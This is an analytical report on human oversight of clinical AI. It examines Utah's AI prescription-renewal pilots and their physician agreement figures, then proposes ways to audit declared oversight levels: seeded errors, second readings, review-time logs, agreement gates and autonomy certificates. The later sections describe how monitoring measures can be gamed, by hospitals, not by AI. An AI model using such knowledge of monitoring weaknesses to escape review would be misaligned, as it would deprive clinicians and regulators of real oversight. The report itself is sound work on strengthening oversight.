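Some reports say physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and others say 97%. Fierce Healthcare explains the difference. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The 97% figure counts all cases in which either physician found the renewal appropriate.

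For every 100 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician approved | 2 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 19 |
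| AI escalated the case and the physician thought it too cautious | 9 |

The 91% is the better measure of how often a physician agrees with the AI, because the 97% comes from a one-sided review. A second physician could overturn the first physician's objections, but nobody gave a second opinion on the approvals, some of which might have worried another physician.

Both figures also come from Doctronic's own physicians, who had reason to want the pilot to succeed. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the software and the physician would both have missed it. The figures don't show how long the physicians spent on each case or how many dangerous renewals they would have caught. But the physicians asked for more information on about one in eleven recommended renewals, so they weren't approving everything automatically.

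The results were less favorable than the evidence in Doctronic's proposal, which cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases. In that study, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The difference doesn't seem to have alarmed the state, which is reasonable because urgent care and long-term prescriptions involve different decisions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases in which physicians disagreed with the AI as posing, at worst, a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence that the service benefited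 patients.

### The October figures

In October 2026, the Utah public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

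Nonalgorithmic doesn't define "completed by the AI". The phrase probably means that the AI recommended a renewal without escalating the request, and a physician then approved the prescription. It could also mean that the AI sent fewer than 600 prescriptions by itself, but that can't be true of most of the period, because physicians were still approving every renewal about seven months in.

On that reading, the AI completed about a quarter of requests at most, which seems to conflict with the 72% in the five-month data. The two figures probably count different things. The 72% may include only cases in which the AI reached a decision, and many patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list before that point. If so, fewer than 600 renewals would mean fewer than about 830 decisions, and roughly 1,500 requests would have ended earlier. This is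 an estimate, and the AI may also have become more cautious after May.

The 13 disagreements fit the earlier results better. If physicians reviewed just under 600 renewals, they disagreed with slightly more than 2%, compared with the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months. The disagreements aren't injuries, and Doctronic says that no patient has had an adverse event. If the physicians objected before the prescriptions went out, the cases are evidence that the review protected patients. With the monthly samples planned for phase three, physicians would see only about one of the 13 on average, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

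It is unclear which phase the pilot is in now. The latest clear statement is from around August, when Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The phase can't be worked out from the number of renewals, because the contract uses the number of patients, and Pavelle says that many return for a second or third prescription. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, with one extension of up to 12 months allowed. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November, so the state presumably granted the extension.

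### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

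The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two. The Department of Commerce called the board's concerns "rooted in misperceptions", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

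The state fairly pointed out that qualified people were reviewing the refills in phase one. The board had written as though nobody was, which was also the impression the headlines gave. But the state answered only half of the objection, because it had designed the pilot to remove that review later. A physician who reads the AI's summary also knows less than one who talks to the patient.

The state also said that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and suggested many changes. KUER notes that the letter didn't give their overall conclusions. According to Perrone, five AI experts oversaw the programme, and none was a doctor.

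The dispute has since become less hostile. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in May the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and to meet with the AI office about regulating such pilots. The two sides later formed a working group.

### Medical records and blood tests

Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting metformin, a diabetes drug, but not that their kidneys have since become too weak for them to take it safely. In JAMA Internal Medicine, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They objected that Doctronic's public materials don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

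The AI can partly compensate by asking patients about their tests, and it escalated some cases because the patients needed new tests. But this depends on patients knowing which tests they have had and what the results were.

In its May 2026 memorandum, the state considers whether to require access to a patient's full medical record. It accepts that the record would help, and that missing information matters most in the long-term conditions the pilot covers. But it argues that ordinary refills often go ahead without full records too. A busy clinic may approve them with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

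The AI office therefore recommended a compromise. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would record the reason if they declined both.

The comparison with ordinary refills is reasonable, but two of the memorandum's other arguments are weak. The memorandum relies partly on the physician review in phase one, although records would matter most after that review ended. It also says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the contract includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, both of which Nonalgorithmic says need blood tests for safe use.

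The memorandum proposes blood tests for some drugs on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit after about 90 days. Those taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. If Doctronic adopted these rules, a single oversight level would describe the service even less well, because patients on blood thinners would see a physician regularly while those on allergy tablets might not.

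### Stricter gates and outside evaluators

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, fills one of the gaps in the Doctronic contract. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review each of the first 250 requests in advance, and they must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them before Legion can end this advance review. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

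Legion could therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fail the first test whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure. The comparison is approximate because the drugs differ and the fact sheet doesn't specify whether a second physician can overturn an objection, which could determine whether a company passes.

A numerical gate is an improvement because the company can't pass it just by waiting for enough patients to use the service. But it also gives the company a reason to prefer reviewers who readily agree, and 250 cases may be too few to reveal a rare but serious error.

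On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's software prescribes creams and gels for acne, so it starts treatments instead of only renewing them. August AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. Expect Fitness uses AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that licensed physical therapists will review these plans at first.

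HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages for Nolla, which appear below beside those for the two earlier pilots:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
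| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

Nolla has the shortest period of advance review, which may be acceptable because acne creams rarely cause serious harm. Its weekly deadline also improves on the Doctronic contract. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from the state before they reduce human oversight, so neither can do so just by reaching a certain number of patients.

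Some of the changes respond to the complaints about Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that August AI's pilot has clearer liability terms, better links to medical records and a drug list sorted by risk.

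The state also recruited outside evaluators, including the Coalition for Health AI, the company Vega Health and a research centre at Stanford. They will judge whether a product meets the state's standards of evidence, which cover its expected benefit, how it could fail and what evidence would change the decision. The state will still decide which companies enter the sandbox.

This gives the state advice that doesn't depend on the company's own physicians. But the role Fox 13 describes mainly concerns whether to admit a product, and an evaluator who approves a good plan can't tell whether physicians will follow it. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's results for the state, which should be a better test of the 97% figure.

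### What one pilot can show

The pilot can measure how often physicians accept an AI's recommendations for a limited list of drugs, but so far it can't show what would happen without the physicians. No injuries were reported in phase one, but that result reflects the work of both the AI and its reviewers, so Doctronic couldn't fairly cite it as evidence that the AI is safe alone.

Injuries could also go unreported. Doctronic must report a harmful outcome to the state only if it learns of one, and a patient who falls ill weeks after a renewal might go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of the company. The state would need to follow up with patients, or a random sample of them, to find these cases.

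The pilot also has no comparison group. When one physician wanted more information, the second usually disagreed, so physicians might also object to many of the refills that their colleagues approve. The state could find out whether the AI was worse by mixing its refills with ordinary ones and asking physicians to judge them without knowing which were which. The AI's patients would still be self-selected, since they chose to use a chatbot, and they may be healthier or less likely to have a regular doctor than other people who need refills.

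The pilot shows that public descriptions don't always exaggerate human involvement, but a single case can't show how often they exaggerate autonomy instead. The mistake was easy to discover because Utah, unusually, published its contract. For most clinical AI systems, a patient who read "autonomous" in a headline would have no such document to check.

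## Testing a declared level against the records

Even a published contract like Utah's describes only the planned oversight. To find out what oversight patients received, an auditor needs the hospital's records and must restate the declared level as a claim that those records could contradict. For a human in or on the loop, the claim is that the promised review happened in time to prevent harm. With the human out of the loop, the hospital promises no review of individual cases, but it usually promises that the software will escalate some of them, and the auditor can test that promise.

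### Six measures and what they miss

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs reviewed | Outputs that a person reviewed, divided by all outputs | Whether the person read them properly |
| Timing of review | Share of reviews that finished before the output took effect, and the delay for the rest | Whether anyone had already acted on an unreviewed output |
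| Time per review | Time between opening an output and approving or changing it | Whether the reviewer was reading or answering the phone |
| Override rate | Outputs that the reviewer changed or rejected, divided by outputs reviewed | Whether the overrides were right, and how many errors the reviewer accepted |
| Escalation rate | Cases that the software handed to a person, divided by all cases | Cases it should have handed over but didn't |
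| Share of seeded errors caught | Planted errors that the reviewer corrected, divided by all planted errors | Kinds of error that nobody planted |

A hospital can review every output and still check very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids to a patient, the full double check had seven items, and participants performed a median of one. A log with a single box for "double-checked" would not show how many items were performed.

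The right share of work to review also depends on the product. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target.

To check timing, the auditor needs to know when anyone who might act on an output could first see it, as well as when somebody signed it. In the emergency department without a radiologist at night, every output would be signed by morning, but staff could have acted on it before then. The delay matters even more with a human on the loop, and Poursoltan and colleagues suggest recording how long corrections take and whether reviewers find errors in time to fix them.

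Review times are more useful for disproving oversight than for proving it. Nobody can check a chest X-ray report against the image in two seconds, so many two-second approvals would be strong evidence against a declared human in the loop. A two-minute review is harder to interpret, because the clinician could have checked the report carefully or left it open on an unattended screen. The auditor should look at the shortest reviews, because an average can hide them.

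The override rate depends on the reviewers as well as the software. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese centre for intravenous drugs where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. They found 0.24% improper in one group of about 40,000 prescriptions, and 1% in a similar-sized group when working in a pharmacist-oriented mode. Unless the prescriptions in the second group were much worse, the pharmacists probably missed most of the improper ones in the first.

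The final decision alone doesn't show whether the AI changed the clinician's mind. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The auditor can then count how often clinicians abandoned a correct answer. This works only if clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's. That step takes extra time and would defeat the purpose of software that writes first drafts.

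The record for an AI agent needs to be longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. For example, if an agent searches a patient's notes and writes a referral letter, a doctor who sees only the letter can't tell that the agent skipped last month's test results. An auditor would want the record to show which steps the reviewer could see.

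### A thousand chest X-rays

Suppose that two hospitals use a tool that drafts a report for every chest X-ray, and that a radiologist reviews each draft before it goes out. Each hospital has 1,000 drafts. Three rates determine what happens to them:

- e is the AI's error rate, the share of drafts that are wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that the radiologist corrects.
- f is the wrongful-override rate, the share of correct drafts that the radiologist changes for the worse.

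The radiologist overrides some drafts because they are wrong and others by mistake, so:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The tool makes more errors at Hospital A, perhaps because its scanners are older, and the radiologists there catch fewer of them:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 2% | 0.9% |
| Detection rate (d) | 40% | 90% |
| Wrongful-override rate (f) | 1% | 0.98% |
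| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | 20 | 9 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 8 | about 8 |
| Correct drafts wrongly changed | about 10 | about 10 |
| Override rate | 1.78% | 1.78% |
| AI errors that get through | 12 | about 1 |

The override rate is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0178 at Hospital A and 0.009 × 0.90 + 0.991 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.0178 at Hospital B. Both hospitals can truthfully report that a radiologist reviewed every draft and overrode 1.8% of them, but for every 1,000 drafts, about 12 AI errors get through at Hospital A and only about one at Hospital B.

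Checking whether each override was justified wouldn't reveal the difference between the hospitals. At both, an expert would find about eight good corrections and ten bad ones. The errors that the radiologists missed are among the roughly 980 drafts they accepted, which an audit of overrides doesn't examine.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If Hospital A's rate fell to 1.2%, the software might have improved so that only 0.5% of its drafts were wrong, in which case three errors per 1,000 drafts would get through. Or the software might be the same and the radiologists might be catching only 10% of its errors, in which case 18 per 1,000 would get through.

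In both hospitals, the radiologists introduce slightly more errors than they remove. The review could still be worthwhile, since correcting eight errors, including a missed collapsed lung, may matter more than causing ten unnecessary follow-up scans. The auditor should therefore record the severity of the errors as well as their number.

### Seeded errors and second readings

An auditor can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors. If each hospital's radiologists received 50 drafts with known errors, those at Hospital A would catch about 20 and those at Hospital B about 45. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 26–55% and 78–97%, which don't overlap. The intervals would overlap if each hospital received only ten planted errors.

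This also gives an estimate of the AI's error rate. If an expert confirms that Hospital A's radiologists made eight good corrections, and the test shows that they catch 40% of errors, the AI must have made about 20 errors (8 ÷ 0.4). At Hospital B, where radiologists catch 90%, eight good corrections imply about nine errors (8 ÷ 0.9). The estimate's accuracy depends on planted errors being as hard to notice as real ones.

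Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, partly because real threats are rare, which makes screeners less likely to report them. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the projected threats.

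Some of the projected threats looked fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons, so the 88% may be too high. A hospital would have the same problem if its planted errors were unusually obvious.

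Planting errors also makes errors more common. Hospital A's radiologists would see 70 wrong drafts instead of 20, and might become more alert. Their detection rate in the test would then be higher than their everyday rate. The auditor could spread the planted errors over several months to limit this effect, but would have to wait longer for a result.

The test must include correct drafts too, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a standard measure that separates a reviewer's skill from their willingness to object:

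d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs wrongly changed)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. d′, which is not the detection rate d, is about 2.1 at Hospital A and 3.6 at Hospital B. Under this model, Hospital A's radiologists could raise their detection rate from 40% to about 67% with no extra skill by objecting more readily, but they would then wrongly change 5% of correct drafts instead of 1%.

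Gan and Gan also point out that seeded errors measure detection only of the kinds of error planted. Detection can vary a lot by type. In the opioid simulation, participants noticed or avoided a median of six of eight hazards, but only 55% noticed that the patient had a documented allergy to the drug. The auditor should therefore plant the most dangerous plausible errors and report each type separately.

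If a hospital relies on staff to take over when the software fails, the auditor should also test how well they perform without it. In Gan and Gan's simulated example, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first breaks down, because staff have stopped practising. Although these figures are not measurements, they show how good results in normal use could hide a weak backup.

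If a radiologist misses an error planted in a real patient's report, the false report could reach the patient's doctor, a risk that has no parallel at the airport. It is safer to plant errors in fictional or old cases and block those reports from leaving the department. Even then, reading these cases takes time from real patients, so a hospital shouldn't add them to an emergency reading list on a busy night.

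Independent re-reading avoids these problems because it uses real outputs. A second radiologist, who hasn't seen the draft or the first radiologist's decision, reads a random sample of the X-rays whose drafts the first radiologist accepted. A sample of 100 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of Hospital A's 12 remaining errors. A sample of 300 would have about a 99% chance, and would include three or four on average. A sample of 300 from Hospital B would probably contain none.

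The second reader can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite research in which AI and people both extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error explained nearly half of the discrepancies between them. A third expert should therefore settle disagreements, preferably without knowing the source of each answer.

When no clinician reviews the AI's output, the auditor needs to compare the AI with ordinary care. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, a paper on breast screening, argues that counting the cancers AI misses isn't enough, because a radiologist might have missed the same ones. The auditor could check this by having ordinary radiologists re-read the images, as long as the hospital later learns which patients had cancer.

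### What agreement and small samples can prove

Regulators may find it simpler to set a minimum agreement rate, like the 98% threshold for Legion Health's first 250 requests in Utah, but meeting that threshold is compatible with a true disagreement rate twice as high as it permits. With four disagreements (1.6%), the most the threshold allows, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 0.4% to 4%.

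The sample is also small enough for luck to affect the result. A product with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 1% would have about an 11% chance of failing. A larger sample would reduce both risks, but patients would wait longer for a good product.

Even in a larger sample, agreement wouldn't show that the AI was correct. Radiologists agree with the chest X-ray tool 98.2% of the time at both hospitals, so each hospital would have the same slightly better than even chance of passing the gate. A radiologist who approved every draft without looking would be certain to pass. The gate can test the AI only if somebody has already shown that the reviewers are good at finding its errors.

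When clinicians and AI disagree, either may be right. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right in 76 of them. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a preliminary study from Singapore, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior doctors. The results may differ partly because the first is based on a majority of radiologists and the second on individual readings. A hospital usually has one reviewer per case, so it shouldn't assume that an override corrects an AI error.

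The absence of harm is weak evidence for a similar reason. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/n. After 250 cases without harm, the rate could still be 1.2%, or about one patient in 83. To show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 is harmed, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without harm and would have to be sure that every injury was reported.

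### Who could do the checking

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together, for instance to see whether the software is becoming less accurate. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A declared level usually describes only the real-time layer, so it doesn't show whether a system has any systemic oversight, and an autonomous system could have more of it than one with a human in the loop.

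The easiest separate reviewer to find is someone inside the hospital. In Gaube and colleagues' example of software that checks head scans for bleeding, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. They know the patients and the workflow, but they are judging their own colleagues.

The hospital has the best access to the logs and can compare departments. But it also chose the declared level, and it may have bought the software to save staff time. Its figures would be more convincing if someone outside the department selected the cases for re-reading.

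Regulators can demand records that a hospital would prefer not to share, but they don't yet have clear standards to apply. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks on human oversight, including whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, and whether the system records its actions. These checks are sensible, but Hospital A could pass all of them.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to test oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button, or can test empirically whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs. Checklists are cheap but may not show that oversight works. Empirical tests need people trained in psychology or user research, and the results may not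 apply elsewhere.

They suggest combining the two, for example by testing empirically when the checklist result is unclear. But Hospital A's checklist would look clear, so it wouldn't prompt a test. A small seeded-error test should probably be routine for any system that relies on a reviewer to prevent serious harm, whatever the checklist shows.

Outside evaluators have less reason to protect the hospital, but they depend on it for data and may want repeat business from whoever pays them. The strongest arrangement is probably for the hospital to run the test while an outside evaluator chooses the cases in secret and publishes the result.

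### Certificates, code and usage logs

Feng and colleagues, who proposed the five user roles from operator to observer, also suggest "autonomy certificates" for AI agents. A government agency, non-profit organisation or company would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would then run private tests. The certificate would apply only to a specific set of tools, prompts and models in a specific environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

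The certificate would improve on self-rating because somebody else would test the claim, and an updated agent couldn't keep its old level unnoticed. But it would cover the agent's behaviour, not how carefully a doctor reads the orders the agent submits for approval.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", also has a weakness. The agent first attempts tasks without help, and the tester then adds human involvement until the agent reaches a target success rate. The test places an agent that succeeds alone at the highest level. This measures how much help the agent needs, which could differ greatly from how much oversight it gets. A very capable agent might need no help but still have instructions to consult a doctor at every step. A certifier should therefore also check when the agent stops to consult a doctor.

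An auditor could look for this in the software's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) had three researchers score ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making AI agents. One AutoGen setting determines whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only about when to stop, or never asks. The researchers placed seven of the ten applications at the most autonomous of three levels of human involvement. They agreed fairly well on this (kappa 0.65) but poorly on what actions the agents could take (0.30), partly because developers had added their own tools.

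Inspecting code takes little effort and avoids the danger of running an unsafe agent. For a hospital, the most useful result would be proof that no order can go out without a clinician's approval. But the inspector needs access to the code and would miss anything that depends on how people use the product. For example, a hospital that lets one doctor approve 500 orders at once could be running the same code as a more careful hospital.

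Usage logs come closer to showing the oversight a system actually receives. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions in which customers' agents used software tools through its Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic calls such estimates an upper bound because it used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic couldn't see reviews that took place later in a customer's own system, so the true share could also be higher.

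The same research shows why auditors shouldn't rely on approvals alone. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted the AI more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop rather than abandoning oversight.

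Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action. It sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Nearly half of the actions it sampled were in software engineering, and it acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in medicine, where a doctor can't run the output to see whether it works. No published study appears to have used logs in this way to check the declared levels of many clinical AI systems.

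### Cost, privacy and gaming

If a second reading takes three minutes, re-reading 300 chest X-rays takes 15 hours of a radiologist's time. A test with 50 drafts containing planted errors and 50 correct drafts takes five hours, plus the time to prepare the cases. A large hospital could probably do both once or twice a year, but a small one with many AI products couldn't repeat them for each product after every update. Langer and colleagues note that it isn't clear how often to retest, or whether a change of staff should trigger a new test.

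Automatic monitoring could help hospitals decide where to spend this time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on radiology data, tracked agreement between humans and AI without needing the correct diagnoses, and found different patterns at different sites. An unusual pattern is a good reason to investigate, but a normal one offers little reassurance because Hospitals A and B would look identical under this kind of monitoring.

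Re-reading patients' records exposes them to more people, and transcripts of conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than an X-ray. Removing names and limiting access would reduce the risk, but privacy measures can also hide problems. Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, and they excluded groups of actions that came from too few customers. In a hospital, a similar rule might exclude the records of a small clinic or of patients with a rare disease, even if oversight was worst there.

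Staff also have reason to worry about surveillance. Managers could use a log of how long each radiologist spends on each image to find understaffed departments, or to discipline the slowest reader. If radiologists expect discipline, they may leave images open to look thorough or approve them quickly to look productive, which would make the times useless as evidence. Hospitals could report results by team and keep them separate from decisions about pay, but they would still need some individual results to identify radiologists who repeatedly miss dangerous errors and need retraining.

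A hospital could game any of these measures. It could open each output automatically so it counts as reviewed, plant only obvious errors, warn staff on the day of the test, or choose reviewers who rarely object. It could also ask reviewers to make a few trivial edits, which would raise the override rate without correcting anything. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the cases, keep the test dates secret, include correct outputs, and decide in advance what counts as a serious error. Using several measures helps too, because trivial edits won't improve a hospital's score on planted errors.

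### A short reporting form

The form below combines these measures and proposals. It isn't an existing standard, and nobody has tested it. The hospital would complete one row for each function of the product, or for each patient group if oversight differs between groups.

| Declared level | Claim to test | Evidence from the logs | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A qualified person reviews every output before it takes effect | Share reviewed in time, the shortest review times, and the override rate | Share of seeded errors caught, share of correct outputs wrongly changed, and errors found by re-reading accepted outputs |
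| Human on the loop | Somebody monitors the outputs and can reverse a mistake in time | Share monitored, delay before review, and time taken to correct errors | Share of seeded errors caught while a correction could still help, and errors found by re-reading outputs that nobody changed |
| Human out of the loop | The software escalates the right cases, and the hospital follows the results | Escalation rate, time until a person responds, and known harm to patients | Share of seeded cases correctly escalated, and errors found by re-reading cases that the software kept |

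Each row would also need the software version, the dates, the number of cases behind every percentage, and the name and employer of whoever did the checking. If the hospital hasn't run a test, it should write "not tested" instead of leaving the space blank.

Hospital A could truthfully enter "human in the loop", with 100% of drafts reviewed in time and an override rate of 1.8%. In the last column, it would have to report that its radiologists caught 20 of 50 seeded errors and that a second reader found, say, four mistakes in 300 accepted drafts. The declared level would still be correct, but a manager deciding whether to rely on the review would know that it misses more than half of the tool's errors.
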